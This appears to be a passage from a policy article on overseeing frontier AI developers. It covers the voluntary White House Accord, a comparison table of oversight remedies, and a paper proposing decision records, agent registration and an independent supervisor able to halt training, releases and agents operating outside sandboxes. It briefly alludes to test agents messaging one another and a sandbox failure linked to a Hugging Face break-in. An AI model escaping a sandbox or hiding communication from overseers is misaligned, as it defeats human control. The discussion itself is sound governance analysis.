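On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

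The Accord has still had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the company may well have met that promise, but he objects that its announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access, made 17 days before the signing. A loosely worded agreement can make it easier for a company to fall short of a more precise pledge.

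The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Who can insist on it | What the checker can see | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Limited authority; controls that lapse when staff leave | The board | Potentially everything | None, but the board has it |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Undetected faults in models and safeguards | OpenAI, by agreement | Material agreed in advance | None |
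| METR at Anthropic | Poor risk judgements; could reveal limited authority | Anthropic, by agreement | Most of what its risk staff see | None |
| EU code and AI Act | Unassigned duties and missing resources | The Commission, under the Act | Documents and models, on demand | Can order a model off the EU market |
| SB 53 | Broken promises and unanswered warnings | California's attorney general | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers' accounts | None; it relies on penalties |
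| White House Accord | Lack of outside checks | Nobody | Whatever each company allows | None |

### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an outsider the power to stop work, a power the assessors lack. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and intervene in time to change the outcome. Under this definition, those people must also answer for failing to do so, and warning, auditing and recommending are not enough to count as control.

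They ask every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most useful figure, because the number of stops could reflect either alert supervision or poor control earlier on.

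#### The decision record

The company would write a record before acting on any consequential decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The company would later add what happened. Recording only release decisions would be too late, so the company would also record earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

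A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary. Challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. If an executive overrode a warning, the summary would name that executive.

Such a record should cover decisions like OpenAI's restart of cyber tests on 7 July. It would have named whoever approved the restart, and might have prompted that person to ask what the agents had been writing to one another. It might also not have helped, because a record contains only what people think to include.

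Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose registering every AI agent with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. If an engineer leaves, her agent stops on its expiry date unless someone renews it. Without that date, it can keep using her permissions for months.

#### The supervisor

The proposed supervisor would be a team with an embedded evaluator's access, independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. The proposal's main comparison is with bank supervision, which Anthropic's chief executive had also cited as a model. A bank supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and the bank cannot cut off its pay. Anthropic's evaluators cannot escalate in this way.

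Participating developers would contribute to a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. That power would cover a short published list of actions:

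- starting a training run above a set amount of compute;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

This list fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because the break-in involved neither a release nor a decision to let agents out of their sandbox. A supervisor would have been more useful if they could also suspend a test whose sandbox had failed.

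#### The two clocks

For each generation of models, the developer would publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a predefined review. It would also publish a rule for what the review must complete before the next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the backlog of unresolved findings "review debt".

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 110 days and a single team reviews them one at a time, taking 150 days for each. The first review finishes 150 days after its model is ready, but the fifth finishes 310 days after, when the developer has already completed its seventh model. Even if every review is thorough, the company could be making decisions about its newest systems with information about old ones.

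The clocks measure delay rather than safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Companies would also have a reason to start the building clock late or define the review narrowly. Once established, the supervisor would therefore keep both clocks and the raw logs.

#### What the proposal rests on

Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from quarantine to the cord that lets a Toyota worker halt the production line. They accept that these are illustrations and do not show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Some failed in their own fields. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could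 benefit if developers had to keep records for such reviews.

The disclosures requested now are the least burdensome part. Any developer could publish who its decision-makers are, its two times and its completion rule without waiting for its rivals. Doing so would reveal little about its models and would not require it to slow down.

### Whether naming a person invites scapegoating

Even a careful decision-maker will eventually approve something that goes wrong. Suppose a research head approves 50 runs a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious incident, and everyone considered that risk acceptable. The chance of at least one incident is about 39% in the first year and 63% over two years. If the company dismisses whoever is recorded as approving the run, it will lose careful people along with careless ones. Others will refuse to approve worthwhile work or avoid the post, adding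 to the turnover the company wanted to reduce.

Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that any review should judge the decision, not the outcome. Reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Someone who did so would have a good defence even after a disaster. The record would also show who owned the decision without making that person responsible for a whole institution's failure.

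This answer is only partly convincing. Reviewers who know that a run ended in a break-in will find it hard to set that knowledge aside when they judge the approval. Decision-makers may also protect themselves by collecting paperwork instead of thinking harder about the risk. The paper concedes that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

The objection is strongest when the named person had no power to refuse. If the record lists a CISO as the owner of cluster security, but the head of research can keep an unsafe cluster open, the record doesn't show who made the decision. The proposal avoids this if the company properly applies the proposal's definition of an owner, because it requires the owner to have real authority and the record to name any executive who overrules a warning. An outsider could check the owner's authority by looking for cases where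 the owner refused and was not overruled.

Leaving names out doesn't prevent scapegoating either. After an incident, a company without a record can choose whom to blame, and the easiest choice may be someone who has left. A dated record makes it harder to blame a former CISO for an exception her successor renewed. The public rarely needs the names of junior staff, who could become targets for harassment or theft. Publishing their job titles and giving their names to the supervisor would achieve nearly as much.

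### Whether an outside stop needs a law

Finding a danger does not give an assessor the legal right to order a company to end a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the supervisor that right by contract at first. They cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, in the days before the Federal Reserve, inspected its members and could suspend or expel them by agreement. Such supervision was later governed by statute. Loan agreements are a closer example, since they often forbid a borrower to sell major assets without the lender's consent.

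A contract can give an outside supervisor a veto without a new statute, but it has three weaknesses. The company has to sign it, and the least careful developer is the least likely to do so. The company may also try to withdraw, or move the work elsewhere, when a stop would be most expensive. And if executives ignore an order to stop, the supervisor has to go to court while the training run continues.

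A developer could reduce the delay by giving the supervisor the technical means to stop a run as well as the right to do so. For instance, OpenAI could issue an outsider a Control Room credential that can stop runs. But OpenAI would still administer that system and could cancel the credential, so the contract would need to treat cancellation as a breach and require the company to report it immediately.

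A binding stop could also put the first company to accept it at a competitive disadvantage, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise. They suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, which would spread the burden. However, an agreement among rivals to restrict their own training might face a challenge under antitrust law, so even the contract could need a government's approval.

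The supervisor would need rules to follow. The paper proposes that these rules state what evidence justifies a stop and how long it lasts, let only the independent body extend an emergency stop, and give the company a fast appeal. Without them, a supervisor could hold up months of work by mistake, or avoid acting out of timidity without having to explain why.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which back its board committee's power over releases, suggest a middle option between private contract and statute. A state could ask for similar terms that cover training and testing and give someone outside the company the power to stop them. But OpenAI's reorganisation gave the two states unusual leverage. For a developer that needs nothing from the state, Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that durable oversight will require legislation, including licences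 and sanctions.
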